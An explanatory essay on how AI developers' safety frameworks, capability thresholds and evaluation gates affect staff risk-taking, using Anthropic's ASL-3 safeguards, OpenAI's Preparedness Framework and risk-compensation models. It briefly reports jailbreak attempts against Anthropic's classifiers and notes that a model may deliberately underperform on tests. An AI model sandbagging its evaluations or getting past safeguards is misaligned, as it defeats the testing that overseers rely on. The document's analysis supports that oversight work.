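# How formal safety frameworks and evaluation gates affect risk-taking by AI developer staff

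## What safety frameworks ask AI company staff to decide

A safety framework is a written policy that sets out how an AI developer tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These risks include help with making biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond what people can oversee. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published theirs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

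Staff have to use judgement at each step of applying a safety framework. Engineers choose and run the tests, advisers read the results, and executives approve the launch. A policy written to contain risk may lead these people to accept less of it, but it might also reassure them, or give them a reason to find less risk than there is.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known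 threat. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Staff use evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. Safeguards, such as misuse filters, user monitoring and tighter security around the model, lower the risk from a model that has reached one. Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), because of the model's cyber capabilities.

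The remaining parts are approval roles, which specify who recommends and who decides, and exceptions, which specify when the company may relax its own requirements. Together these rules create gates, points at which work cannot proceed until staff have a test result or a named person's approval.

Companies differ in how much of this they include. All twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain safeguards for deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its policy, according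 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so some of the rules below may no longer be in force.

### One model at the gates

Suppose a company with rules like OpenAI's from April 2025 has nearly finished training a model called Heron. The company, the model and its scores are invented.

Staff must first decide what to test and how thoroughly to test it. Heron falls within the framework, which covers every frontier model meant for outside release. Staff need more judgement when a model is derived from one that the company has already found to be below High. Such a model ordinarily needs no new safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything a determined attacker could get from the model, which means using the most capable settings, a variant that hardly ever refuses,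 and the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). Even so, the company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A team with two weeks can try five scaffolds or fifty, and its choice is a decision about risk, because the highest score counts and each further attempt can raise the measured capability but never lower it.

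Before testing, the company sets an "indicative threshold" for its automated tests, a score that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached High. In this example, the threshold is 60% on a set of questions about laboratory work. Heron scores 56% with the standard scaffold and 61% with one that an engineer wrote last week. Staff also find that three of the questions have faulty answer keys. They report all this to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide whether Heron has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, for instance by outside experts or in a laboratory. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" to interpret such evidence, so the rules allow an adviser who wants to launch to focus on the faulty keys and a worried one to focus on the 61%.

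If the group decides that Heron is at High, staff write a second report listing the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. They might argue that Heron refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal), that monitors would catch an abuser in time, or that only trusted customers will have access. Suppose hired testers break through Heron's filter after forty hours. Whether that is long enough is a matter of judgment, because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but no numerical threshold is given. The group may recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for better safeguards. OpenAI adds that the group will try to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

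Then a rival releases a model as capable as Heron with weaker safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its own requirements in this situation if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Staff would have to judge the rival's model and safeguards largely from the outside, while under commercial pressure from that rival.

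The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on release, "including accepting any residual risks", and may do so without the advisory group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Staff face similar questions before a model is launched. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates the protections for research, internal use and external release, so Heron's makers would have been weighing its risks well before customers saw it. Outsiders now also have some role in checking the evidence. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request external review of the company's risk reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that are to independently evaluate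 its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### What counts as taking a risk

Studying whether frameworks change risk-taking requires a definition of the term that does not depend on outcomes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and says that a company that releases a model "necessarily" accepts some risk. Its example is a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

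Accepted risk is the risk that decision-makers take on, knowingly or not, when they let a model proceed. For a harm of fixed severity, it is the probability *p* of that harm, judged on the best evidence that staff had or could reasonably have obtained, which may differ from the number they wrote down. If staff put the chance of severe harm at 0.1% in the report on Heron when the evidence supported 1%, the company has accepted a 1% risk.

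A company's record of harm is a poor guide to *p*, the chance that a release causes a disaster. A company has about a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without a disaster if *p* is 1%, and about a 99% chance if *p* is 0.1%. A clean record over ten releases therefore hardly distinguishes a careful company from one that runs ten times the risk, and a single disaster could happen at either.

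A company's total risk depends on how many models it releases as well as the risk of each release. If the releases are independent and equally risky, the chance of at least one severe harm in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the risk per release. Imagine that a framework halves the risk per release from 0.2% to 0.1%, and that the company, now confident in its procedure, releases twelve models a year instead of four. Its yearly risk rises from about 0.8% to about 1.2%, even though each release is safer. This example is invented, but OpenAI did give more frequent deployment as one of its reasons for revising its framework in 2025.

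A framework's effect is the difference between how much risk staff accept with it and how much the same staff, under the same competition, would accept without it. If a company accepted a 0.1% risk per release in 2024 and accepts 0.5% in 2026, its framework may still have reduced risk-taking, because models have become more capable and rivals faster, and the same people might have accepted 1% without it. Comparing companies is also misleading, because a company that writes a strict framework may have hired cautious people to begin with. Without a framework, Heron's engineers would presumably still have run some tests and argued about the launch, and a framework can displace that informal caution as well as add to it.

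No controlled study appears to have made this comparison with AI company staff. The available evidence is indirect, and comes from experiments on other people, industries with longer records, and what AI companies have done when a launch was at stake.

### How much the frameworks leave open

A framework that specifies more in advance leaves less for the people who apply it to decide. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much the twelve published frameworks specify. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and scored every framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%. Wording like "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher scored the sections on identifying, analysing and treating risk, another scored governance, and two more checked the results.

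The median score was 18%. Cohere scored lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. A company that adopted the best provision found at any of the twelve companies for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The median is low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding and comes from industries with decades of practice. The 54% figure matters more because it shows that much stronger commitments than the typical company's already exist among its competitors.

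Staff like those in the Heron story can usually find out who decides, but they will have much more trouble finding out which result ought to stop them. Ten of the twelve companies score 50% or more for describing how they decide whether to proceed or stop. But eight score 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, none gives a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse (such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks), and none expresses the risk it will tolerate as a probability combined with a severity.

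Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice. A company earns marks for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The scoring also involves judgement, and their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write one of the frameworks, G42's, which came third. The Anthropic text they scored is out of date, because the company replaced it in February 2026.

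Some of these policies are no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts New York's RAISE Act among the laws that build on company frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

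### Three views of the effect on staff

One view is that frameworks make staff more careful. On this view, a rule that sets a deadline and names a responsible person is a forcing function, meaning that it makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Anthropic uses the term for what it regards as a past success of its own policy. If this is right, Heron's makers run tests they would not otherwise have scheduled, build safeguards sooner, and delay or restrict the launch when those safeguards fall short. They accept less risk per release than they would have without the framework. Delays are only part of the evidence for this view, since a company that prepares its safeguards early may pass the gate on time.

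Others expect a framework to lead staff to accept more risk. One possible reason is risk compensation, in which a passed test makes staff feel safe enough to go further, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Staff may also feel that testing was a good deed that earned them some latitude, which psychologists call moral licensing. In either case, the assessment of Heron may be perfectly honest, but after a pass staff would grant wider access, launch sooner, or look less hard at dangers the tests did not cover than if there had been no test.

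The remaining view is that the problem starts earlier, in the assessment. Once a finding of "High" means months of work for the company, everyone involved has a reason to prefer a different finding. Koessler and colleagues object that limits set directly in terms of risk may reward artificially low estimates, and a capability threshold could give staff the same incentive. If so, scores should cluster just below the threshold. The same staff, given the same evidence about Heron, should also report a lower risk when their answer triggers a burdensome safeguard than when nothing depends on it. Assessors with no stake in the launch should report a higher risk than those staff do.

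## The case that frameworks make staff more careful

The designers of safety frameworks expected them to change what staff work on long before a launch decision. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives their original reasoning. A developer adopting such a policy has to decide which dangerous abilities its current protections could not handle, what protections it would need for them, and which tests are most urgent. The policy then "commits an AI developer to succeed at these protective measures" if the developer wants to keep building more capable models, which gives people who care mainly about the next launch a reason to help the people who build safeguards.

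METR argued that staff who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still accept the same rule, because development would halt only if tests showed a dangerous ability. That depends on accurate tests, and METR warned that the science behind them was very new.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its framework, and led the rewrite that took effect in February 2026. That month he published an account of the earlier version's good and bad effects on the company. He describes its main purpose as serving as a forcing function. In his view, a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly tied to safety, and that was enough without the commitment being unbreakable.

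### From a public goal to everyday friction

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes Heron wants a stronger misuse filter, and the company has no framework. She has to persuade the server team, which worries about cost and speed, and the customer team, which worries about blocked requests. Each can reasonably say that something else comes first. Heron may end up with a weak filter even though nobody at the company is reckless.

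A public goal makes it easier for staff to coordinate on safety work. Anthropic (2023) described its first policy as a "public commitment" intended to establish "clear expectations and accountability". Once leadership has announced a goal, everyone at the company knows it and knows that their colleagues know it too. An engineer no longer has to argue that a safety filter matters, and the server team can expect the other teams to do their part.

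A framework also makes one person responsible for the work. At Anthropic, this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out its policy. Karnofsky, who advised and reported to the officer, writes that the officer took part in many decisions across the company that could affect the goal and met regularly with people from many departments.

Someone who wants to weaken the filter now has to raise it with a named person, who can take it to the leadership. Karnofsky thinks this gave the policy most of its force. Any action or omission that endangers a declared goal "hits friction and potential escalation", and he expects much of the enforcement to come from embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews. Other employees can add to the friction through Anthropic's channels for reporting suspected breaches of the policy. In February 2026, the company added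 a way to ask informally whether something is a breach.

Reviewing compliance with a framework can reveal even small lapses. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It began to track the missing techniques systematically. It also relaxed the deadline it had missed, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six on the grounds that rushed tests were worse.

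### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Karnofsky's main example is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that Anthropic's policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the most likely attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get them, the attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's protections on most questions in a field. At the time, such jailbreaks were easy to find for most AI models.

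Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check each request and each answer as it appears and block harmful ones. In a public test of an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers in its products were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. It therefore added slower monitoring, rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak, paid surveillance of black markets, and a procedure to retrain the classifiers on new attacks. In one experiment, retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

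Blocked biology questions cause problems for people who have no part in building the classifiers, so the project needed a lot of cooperation. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's production systems, keep them fast and cheap to run, and change those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to answer customer complaints, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. Many of these people had different managers, other priorities, and their own views of what was dangerous.

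Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like its policy. He writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, and that without it some people would have cared about the goal and others would not. When a safeguard depends on many people, a modest change in their priorities can decide whether it works. In a hypothetical case where six groups must each do their part, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, all six succeed only about 26% of the time. If a declared goal raises each group's chance to 95%, that figure rises to about 74%.

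Anthropic likewise concluded in 2026 that its policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". Karnofsky is less sure that these particular safeguards deserved so much of the company's effort.

The timing supports their account. Anthropic published an outline of its planned ASL-3 protections in October 2024. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. When it launched Opus 4, it still had not established the need but could not rule it out. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company without a threshold could easily have waited for that evidence before building any protections.

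### Goals that staff can reach

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any filter. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must now use a physical key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. The most experimental control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a hypothetical model's weights took up one terabyte and only ten gigabytes could leave each day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic called this control a forcing function in its own right, because staff had to work out how data was leaving the company's systems before they could limit it.

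Karnofsky credits the policy with building the company's security capacity faster. But he isn't sure that protecting model weights was the best use of that capacity, and he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read it as a lower standard, which he thinks the company probably met without the limits on outgoing data. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic settled the question by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor,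 and it may only have ruled out an impractical interpretation, but the company made it in the same month it declared the standard met.

The next level, ASL-4, went worse. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in the next two years or so without halting or drastically slowing AI development. The urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky also felt pressure to judge that models were below the threshold.

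He concludes that a forcing function works best when its goal is ambitious but achievable, and that the goal must remain worth reaching as circumstances change. This seriously limits the case for frameworks. Staff know roughly how to make jailbreaks harder, but nobody may know which safeguards would be enough for the most extreme risks. If so, a framework would be least able to make staff careful about the risks that most require care.

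Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moves the company's own goals into a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Karnofsky says his colleagues wrote with this condition in mind. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported reaching two of the Roadmap's goals: launching a set of ambitious research projects, and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are early steps, and neither strengthened a safeguard by itself.

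### Having to write down the reasons

Anthropic wrote its safeguards report to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that collecting the information in one place gave staff a much better idea of their weakest points and of which claims the argument depended on.

Some of those claims are specific. Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. It said its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance. If a significant change in the evidence threatened the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and act within 30 days. The jailbreak estimate gave the team a figure to compare with later experience, which simply calling the filter "robust" would not have done.

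The report also affected later decisions. Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the real-time classifiers, after checking that they are legitimate, follow its rules and have adequate security. Karnofsky says that when staff discussed these exemptions or changes to the classifiers, people often pointed out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". Suppose a drug company asks Heron's makers to turn off the filter for its chemists. "They are a big customer" may persuade people in a meeting, but it would look bad in a published report, so staff who want to grant the exemption need a reason they would be willing to defend.

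*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The staff who write one start from the assumption that the system is unsafe. They must show that they followed their company's framework and also explain why a model that satisfies the framework is safe enough to release.

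For example, the argument that Heron is below the High threshold because of its lower score depends on the unstated claim that nobody will soon build a better scaffold, but one of its engineers already had. In a sketch of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvement in scaffolds and must write a new case once that allowance runs out. A written argument also helps people who disagree, such as the adviser who distrusts the answer keys and the one who worries about the 61%, to find the exact claim on which they differ. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a separate internal team review the case before the leadership decides.

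The evidence that frameworks make staff more careful is limited. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can create false assurance, and some have failed in aviation.

A company that judges its own argument can also choose a convenient standard. Anthropic acknowledged that its policy could be read as requiring protection against every path to harm, or safeguards that never fail, but interpreted it as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths. It kept the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders could not fully check its assumption that attackers need weeks of help. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

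Colleagues read the argument first, and some know the confidential details and can object. But they work for the same company and may want the same launch, so writing down reasons is probably more reliable at catching careless thinking than wishful thinking.

### Doubts about the ASL-3 story

Karnofsky has a stake in his account, because he was defending a rewrite he had led. But he volunteers much that is awkward for him and his employer, including the doubts about security and his own part in setting unreachable goals, which makes his description of what staff did more credible.

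His explanation of why the policy worked calls for more caution. He credits shared knowledge and embarrassment, which the 2026 policy keeps, and gives little weight to the threat of a halt, which the 2026 policy largely drops. METR's original argument relied on that threat. Readers can accept that the policy got the classifiers built and still doubt that a policy without the threat would have done so.

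Nobody can observe what the same staff would have done without the policy, and they might have built the classifiers anyway. The best evidence that the policy changed what staff did comes from its less successful effects. Staff concentrated on protecting weights because the policy required it, and Karnofsky now questions whether they should have. People following only their own judgement would probably have divided their effort differently. This suggests that the policy redirected effort, but it doesn't show that the total amount of care increased.

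The ASL-3 story is direct evidence about AI company staff, but it comes from a single company where many people were already committed to the goal, so it is also weak evidence about other companies. Karnofsky himself expects a framework to have little or no effect at a company with little interest in reducing risk, which would probably abandon the policy once it became burdensome.

Even if the policy did produce better safeguards, releasing a more dangerous model can cancel the gain, just as more frequent releases can. Suppose releasing a model without the new safeguards carries a risk *r*, and the safeguards multiply that risk by *s*. If they also lead the company to release a model that would be *k* times as dangerous without them, the accepted risk becomes *s* × *k* × *r*, which is lower than *r* only if *s* × *k* is less than 1. For example, if the safeguards halve the risk (*s* = 0.5)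 but the model is three times as dangerous (*k* = 3), the accepted risk rises by 50%.

A good reply for Opus 4 is that the likely alternative was the same model with weaker protections. Anthropic thought its older protections might be sufficient, and Karnofsky doubts that any leading AI company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. With that alternative, *k* equals 1, and any safeguard that works reduces the risk. The reply is less convincing for a model so dangerous that nobody would release it unprotected, because there the safeguards make the release possible. METR intended this, so that a developer able to prevent misuse and theft could keep offering a model that has dangerous abilities but might also be very useful in medicine.

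### What would settle the question

Anthropic's records of exemption requests would be a good first place to test whether having to explain decisions makes staff more careful. Reviewers who didn't know the dates could rate the danger of requests made before and after the company published its safeguards report. If staff did become more careful, approvals of the riskiest requests should have fallen after the report, while approvals of harmless ones stayed about the same.

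Companies add thresholds for different risks at different times, so a broader study could compare how quickly the same company's safeguards improved for a risk that had just gained a threshold and for a similarly severe risk that had none. The study would show that staff had become more careful overall only if safeguards improved faster for the first risk and did not get worse for the second. Independent assessors would also need to estimate the risk of each release with the safeguards the company used and with those it had planned before adopting the threshold. Otherwise the study would measure only how much the company had built, not how much that reduced the risk.

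A rough test of Karnofsky's explanation began with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. If he is right that shared knowledge and embarrassment mainly motivated staff, they should continue to deliver difficult safeguards on time under the Roadmap. If the threat of a halt mainly motivated them, missed deadlines or easier goals should start to appear.

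## The case that frameworks lead staff to accept more risk

Risk compensation could cancel the benefit of a safeguard that works. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described the theory as the claim that people "use up" extra safety by acting in riskier ways.

Staff can accept more risk without being careless or dishonest. If Heron's makers add a good misuse filter and then release the model to everyone instead of a few vetted customers, they may be giving up some of the added safety to reach a wider market.

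### How safety work can raise the risk

The economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of this trade in 2024. A developer chooses *C*, which measures how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys the system. At *C* = 0, the developer does as much as it can without any risk of catastrophe, so it may still sell useful products. Other people have already done an amount *S* of safety work. The chance that everyone survives is exp(−*C*/*S*), which falls with *C* and rises with *S*.

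In a catastrophe, the developer gets nothing. Otherwise it gets *C* + *k*, where *k* now stands for the value it places on a world in which it stays at zero. Its expected payoff is therefore

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

More capability increases the reward for survival but makes survival less likely. The derivative of the payoff with respect to *C* is exp(−*C*/*S*) × (1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*), which equals zero when *C* + *k* = *S*. The developer therefore chooses *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is below *k*.

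When *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the developer chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of survival is 0.61. If outside researchers then double *S* to 4, the developer raises *C* to 3 and the chance of survival falls to 0.47. If the developer had left *C* at 1, it would have risen to 0.78.

| Situation | Actual *S* | *C* | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety work | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
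| *S* doubles, developer changes nothing | 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| *S* doubles, developer adjusts | 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| Developer wrongly believes that *S* has doubled | 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

A rational developer can give up more safety than it received. Doubling *S* lets the developer double *C* at the same chance of survival, so safety work reduces the risk that comes with each unit of capability. The prospect of losing *k*, the good outcome it already has, restrains the developer. As *C* grows, *k* becomes a smaller part of what is at stake, and the developer protects it less. If *k* were zero, survival would be 0.37 however much safety work anyone did. With *k* = 1, the developer takes no risk until *S* exceeds 1, and survival then falls from certainty towards 0.37 as *S* grows.

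Aviation shows that safety improvements can lead to more accidents by encouraging use. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer would crash. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements made each flight much safer without making pilots much more reckless.

The exact numbers depend on the formula for survival, which Trammell chose partly because it is easy to work with. Risk compensation should be weaker when safety work mainly protects a system the company would have released anyway, and stronger when it lets the company release a more dangerous one.

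### Gates that staff trust too much

In the last row of the table, nobody has done extra safety work, but the developer believes that *S* is 4. It therefore chooses *C* = 3 and expects a 0.47 chance of survival, when the real chance is 0.22.

Taking more risk because of imaginary safety work is worse than ordinary risk compensation, even by the developer's own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 when the safety work is real, but falls to 0.89 when the work is imaginary, below the 1 the developer could have had by staying at zero.

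In this model, a developer that judges *S* correctly keeps the chance of survival at or above 0.37, provided *k* is not negative. But if it believes *S* is *b* times its real value, the chance of survival is exp(−(*b* − *k*/*S*)), which approaches zero as *b* grows. If the real *S* is still 2 and the developer believes it is 6, the chance of survival is only 0.08.

Staff who overrate a gate accept more risk because their behaviour changes as soon as they trust it, whether or not the test behind it works. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI invite such trust. They reviewed versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay, but the three writers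 speak only for themselves.

Collman and colleagues mainly object that the frameworks treat a model's measured capability as its real capability. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find it or that the model deliberately underperformed. To show how the wording hides this, Collman and colleagues insert the missing qualifications into the companies' sentences. For example, they add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 standard was appropriate for all its current models.

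They also found that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a test that wrongly indicated danger, but gave it no way to notice a test that wrongly indicated safety. In Heron's case, staff would closely examine the faulty answer keys that produced a score of 61%, but might never look for the better scaffold that would have raised a score of 56%.

Even a fairly good test can increase the total risk if staff overreact to a pass. Suppose 30 of 100 models like Heron could really help someone make a weapon, and a test catches 24 of them. Without the test, staff would be wary and give each model to a small group of customers. With it, they fix or withhold the 24 and release the other 76, including the six dangerous models it missed, more widely. If expected harm is proportional to the number of users, the test reduces harm as long as the wider release reaches fewer than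 five times as many people. Beyond that, the six missed models do more expected harm than all 30 would have done with the smaller groups.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of how often their tests miss a danger, how reliable their safeguards are, and how much total risk remains, including from threats nobody has thought of. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive models out of its framework's commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Yet the same framework called for a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk.

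This criticism applies more to the documents than to the people who use them. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly answers it by treating each round of testing as a lower bound. Staff may also know more about a test's weaknesses than the framework describes, and Karnofsky found that writing the ASL-3 report made his colleagues more aware of their weakest points. False assurance is more likely among people who see only the result, such as an executive who reads that Heron is "below High" and never hears about the second scaffold.

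### Whether developers are holding back

Risk compensation can occur only if a developer is holding back for the sake of safety, and critics of Trammell's argument doubt that AI companies are doing so. If a company is already building and releasing as much as it profitably can, a new safeguard can't lead it to go further.

Adding an upper limit on *C* to the model shows this. Suppose a system bigger or more widely available than *C* = 1 would cost more than it earned. When *S* rises from 2 to 4, the developer stays at *C* = 1 and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78, as the safety researchers hoped. With a limit of 2, survival falls to 0.51 at *S* = 3, then recovers to 0.61 at *S* = 4 and 0.78 at *S* = 8.

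Trammell largely accepted this for the AI systems of 2024 and took no firm position on how large the effect is in AI. He replied that a future system might promise enormous benefits but carry a large risk of catastrophe. Its developer would then have a strong reason to hold back, and safety work could lead it to release a great deal of capability it had been withholding.

A critic answered that many kinds of safety work, including model evaluations, also help developers agree on how large the risk is. This matters because a developer that underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead. Trammell agreed that evaluations can work differently from pure safety work, since they may correct a developer's beliefs without making the system safer. He also suggested pairing safety work with a cap on *C*. A gate that stops a model from proceeding is such a cap, so a strict framework could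 prevent the risk compensation that its safeguards would otherwise cause.

A framework can't speed up a company that would have gone at full speed without one, so the danger of added risk is greatest where staff would otherwise have been cautious but settle for meeting the framework's threshold. Frameworks may well do the most good at these same companies, because Karnofsky expects them to achieve little at a company that doesn't care about the risk.

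### When several companies compete

Competition changes how much each developer gains by taking a risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone, including the winner.

They asked what happens when computing power becomes cheaper, which lets developers spend more on both aims. With identical developers, the answer depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance grows. They write the odds that a developer avoids a disaster as

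*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*), with performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*.

Here *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the computing power used for safety and for performance, *A* and *B* measure how productive each use is, and *α* and *β* measure how fast the returns grow. *θ* is the penalty to safety from performance. If a developer doubles the computing power for both, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*).

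Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling both kinds of spending raises that chance to about 91.5% if *θ* is 0.5, but lowers it to about 86% if *θ* is 2. A growing safety budget therefore doesn't prove that a company is accepting less risk.

A developer that thinks safety is easy to achieve sees less need to spend on it, so a framework that gives staff an inflated view of their safeguards could lower safety spending. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power for the more cautious of two developers usually makes the world safer if that developer is much more worried about safety than its rival, but often makes the world less safe if it is only slightly more worried.

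Publishing test results may have a better effect. Jensen and colleagues describe related work in which making capabilities public reduces risk, except when rivalry in the race is intense and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees a win.

In Trammell's model, competition could plausibly strengthen or weaken risk compensation. He expects stronger compensation in races, because a small gain in speed can decide who wins. But a rival's launch may also make staying at zero less attractive, which lowers *k*. A lower *k* means more risk at any given *S* and less caution for new safety work to undo. At *S* = 2, for example, lowering *k* from 1 to 0 cuts survival from 0.61 to 0.37, but doubling *S* then leaves survival unchanged instead of reducing it. A reckless race could therefore show little risk compensation and still be very dangerous.

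None of these models measures how real people behave. The best-known attempts to do that concern drivers.

### What drivers did with safer cars

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the safety devices that American regulators required from the mid-1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual brakes. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and concluded in 1975 that regulation had not reduced deaths. According to Vrolix's *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), Peltzman found that accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that more of them damaged property. Drivers seemed to have responded to the extra protection by driving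 faster or less carefully.

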